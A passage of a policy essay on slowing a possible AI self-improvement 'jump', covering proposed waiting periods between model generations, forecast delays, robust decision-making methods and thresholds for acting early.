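Amodei also proposed a waiting period for each much more capable new model. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use the model to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent AI from building its successors without human guidance.

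*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both versions in the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland did the same.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days later |
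| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they aren't independent because they come from versions of one model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also depend on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Each day of a waiting period slows the feedback loop more than a day of pretraining delay, because the waiting period lengthens every turn of the loop. In Ord's terms, it sets a minimum generation time. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, and it works much like the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's reactor slow enough to manage. But it doesn't stop the loop, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

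Four extra months could matter to a government that had prepared. In the last section's example, a new law arrived six months too late even with scenarios written beforehand. With a 60-day waiting period, the law would still be about two months late, but a government that also used a trigger would have time to spare.

Critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the waits would not add that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, so waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who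 slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

Lifland, too, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China is determined to race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

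According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic's June report described a middle way in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that the obstacle was always getting rivals to commit, rather than knowing what to do. It learned this when it tried to set up a neutral body to trace cyberattacks, and found commitment especially hard to get when rivals would have to share data and might lose an advantage.

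That objection is strong against expecting an agreement to appear during a jump, but weaker against preparing in advance. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification tools early, create the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and clarify how military deterrence would apply, so that a rival doesn't misread a sudden acceleration. None of these steps guarantees an agreement, but early work on verification would remove the delay that the AI Futures Project found in its own plan for a pause.

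### Planning without exact probabilities

Forecasts of a jump are too unstable to support a plan that works only if one of them is right. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for this kind of problem. Planners use a computer to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They can wait to estimate how likely each future is until they know which ones matter to the choice.

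One common test of a plan's robustness is regret, which is how much worse the plan turns out than the best plan for the future that occurs. The table gives invented total costs for three plans, including the cost of the measures and the damage they fail to prevent.

| Plan | No jump | Slow jump | Fast jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 0 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Prepare: reports, drafted orders, triggers | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
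| Slow AI down now | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Preparation is never far from the best choice here, so a government could choose it without agreeing on any probabilities. This depends on the figure of 7, which assumes that a prepared response still works once a fast jump has begun. If the response mostly failed and the figure were 19 instead, preparation's largest regret would rise to 13 and slowing down would be the more robust plan. People who fear losing control of AI and people who mainly fear disruption can therefore use the same method and reach different answers.

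Adaptive pathways are a method for planning when to act. Planners lay out a sequence of measures, work out when each one will stop being good enough, and choose a signal that will come early enough to put the next one in place. The flood plan for the Thames estuary in London works this way. The authorities watch the sea level and other signs, and the faster the water rises, the sooner they move to larger defences.

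A plan for AI could set measures in advance, starting with reporting, adding waiting periods when AI does half of the research, and halting new training if progress reached three times today's pace. Reporting makes sense even without much confidence that a jump is coming. But this stepwise approach may be too slow for AI. Planners have decades to respond to rising seas, whereas if the pace of AI progress doubled every three months, several thresholds could be crossed before the first new measure took effect.

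### What can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems we might prepare for now, but they argue that two kinds can't wait. The first kind will arrive before such AI does, for example if a weaker system helps someone make a new weapon. The second kind can be solved only beforehand, for example by an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives. Countries and companies have more reason to sign such an agreement while none of them knows who will be ahead.

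People need time to consider even excellent advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

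Governments can start making slow institutions faster now. They can remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI, and build and test AI tools for negotiation and decisions before they need them. They can also spread data centres and chip suppliers across democratic countries so that no small group controls them all. Officials who already understand the subject would need less time to catch up in a crisis. Detailed technical work, such as finding flaws in security software, is a better candidate to leave until later, since AI may soon do it faster and nobody has to agree to the result.

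### When is it worth acting early?

Suppose that responding late to a jump does 20 times as much harm as acting early, and that acting early fully prevents the harm from being late. By the last section's rule for precautions, acting early is better whenever the probability of a jump is more than 1 in 20, or 5%.

Early action rarely works completely. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes 1/(20e).

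| Share of the loss that early action prevents | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 5% or less | never |

Side effects raise the threshold too. If a slowdown also delayed useful medicines or let a more reckless rival take the lead, its harm might be 3 instead of 1, and an action that prevented half the loss would be worthwhile only above a 30% probability.

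The same rule explains why companies may act later than the public would like. A company that slows down bears the whole cost of 1, but if it would bear only a tenth of the loss from being late, it compares 1 with 2p and has no financial reason to act until a jump is 50% likely.

### False alarms, movable thresholds and early rules

A sensitive trigger will often give false alarms. Suppose a jump has a 5% chance of starting in a given year, and an alarm sounds in 90% of the years when a jump is coming and 10% of the years when none is. About two thirds of the alarms would be false. Acting on them is still right on the original numbers, because a jump is 32% likely after an alarm and less than 1% likely without one. The expected loss is 0.24 a year, compared with 1 for a government that always acts or never acts.

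People become less responsive after repeated false alarms. A government that shuts down training runs over two false alarms may lose the political support to do it again. An early alarm should therefore trigger a modest response, such as more frequent reports or a short waiting period.

Companies can also move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The reasoning is plausible, but it means the promise held only until keeping it might have hurt the company. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. A trigger meant to bind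 a company has to be in a law or a contract that the company can't rewrite by itself.

The opposite danger is a rule that nobody can change once it is out of date. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a company has passed a threshold. A law written in early 2026 might well have used time horizons, but by August the AI Futures Project no longer trusted them as its only guide. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the duty to respond, the deadline and the adjudicator, while letting an agency revise the measurement. Amodei's waiting period works this way, since the law sets a starting length and an agency can extend it. This flexibility takes time, though, because the agency may still have to make its choices during the jump.
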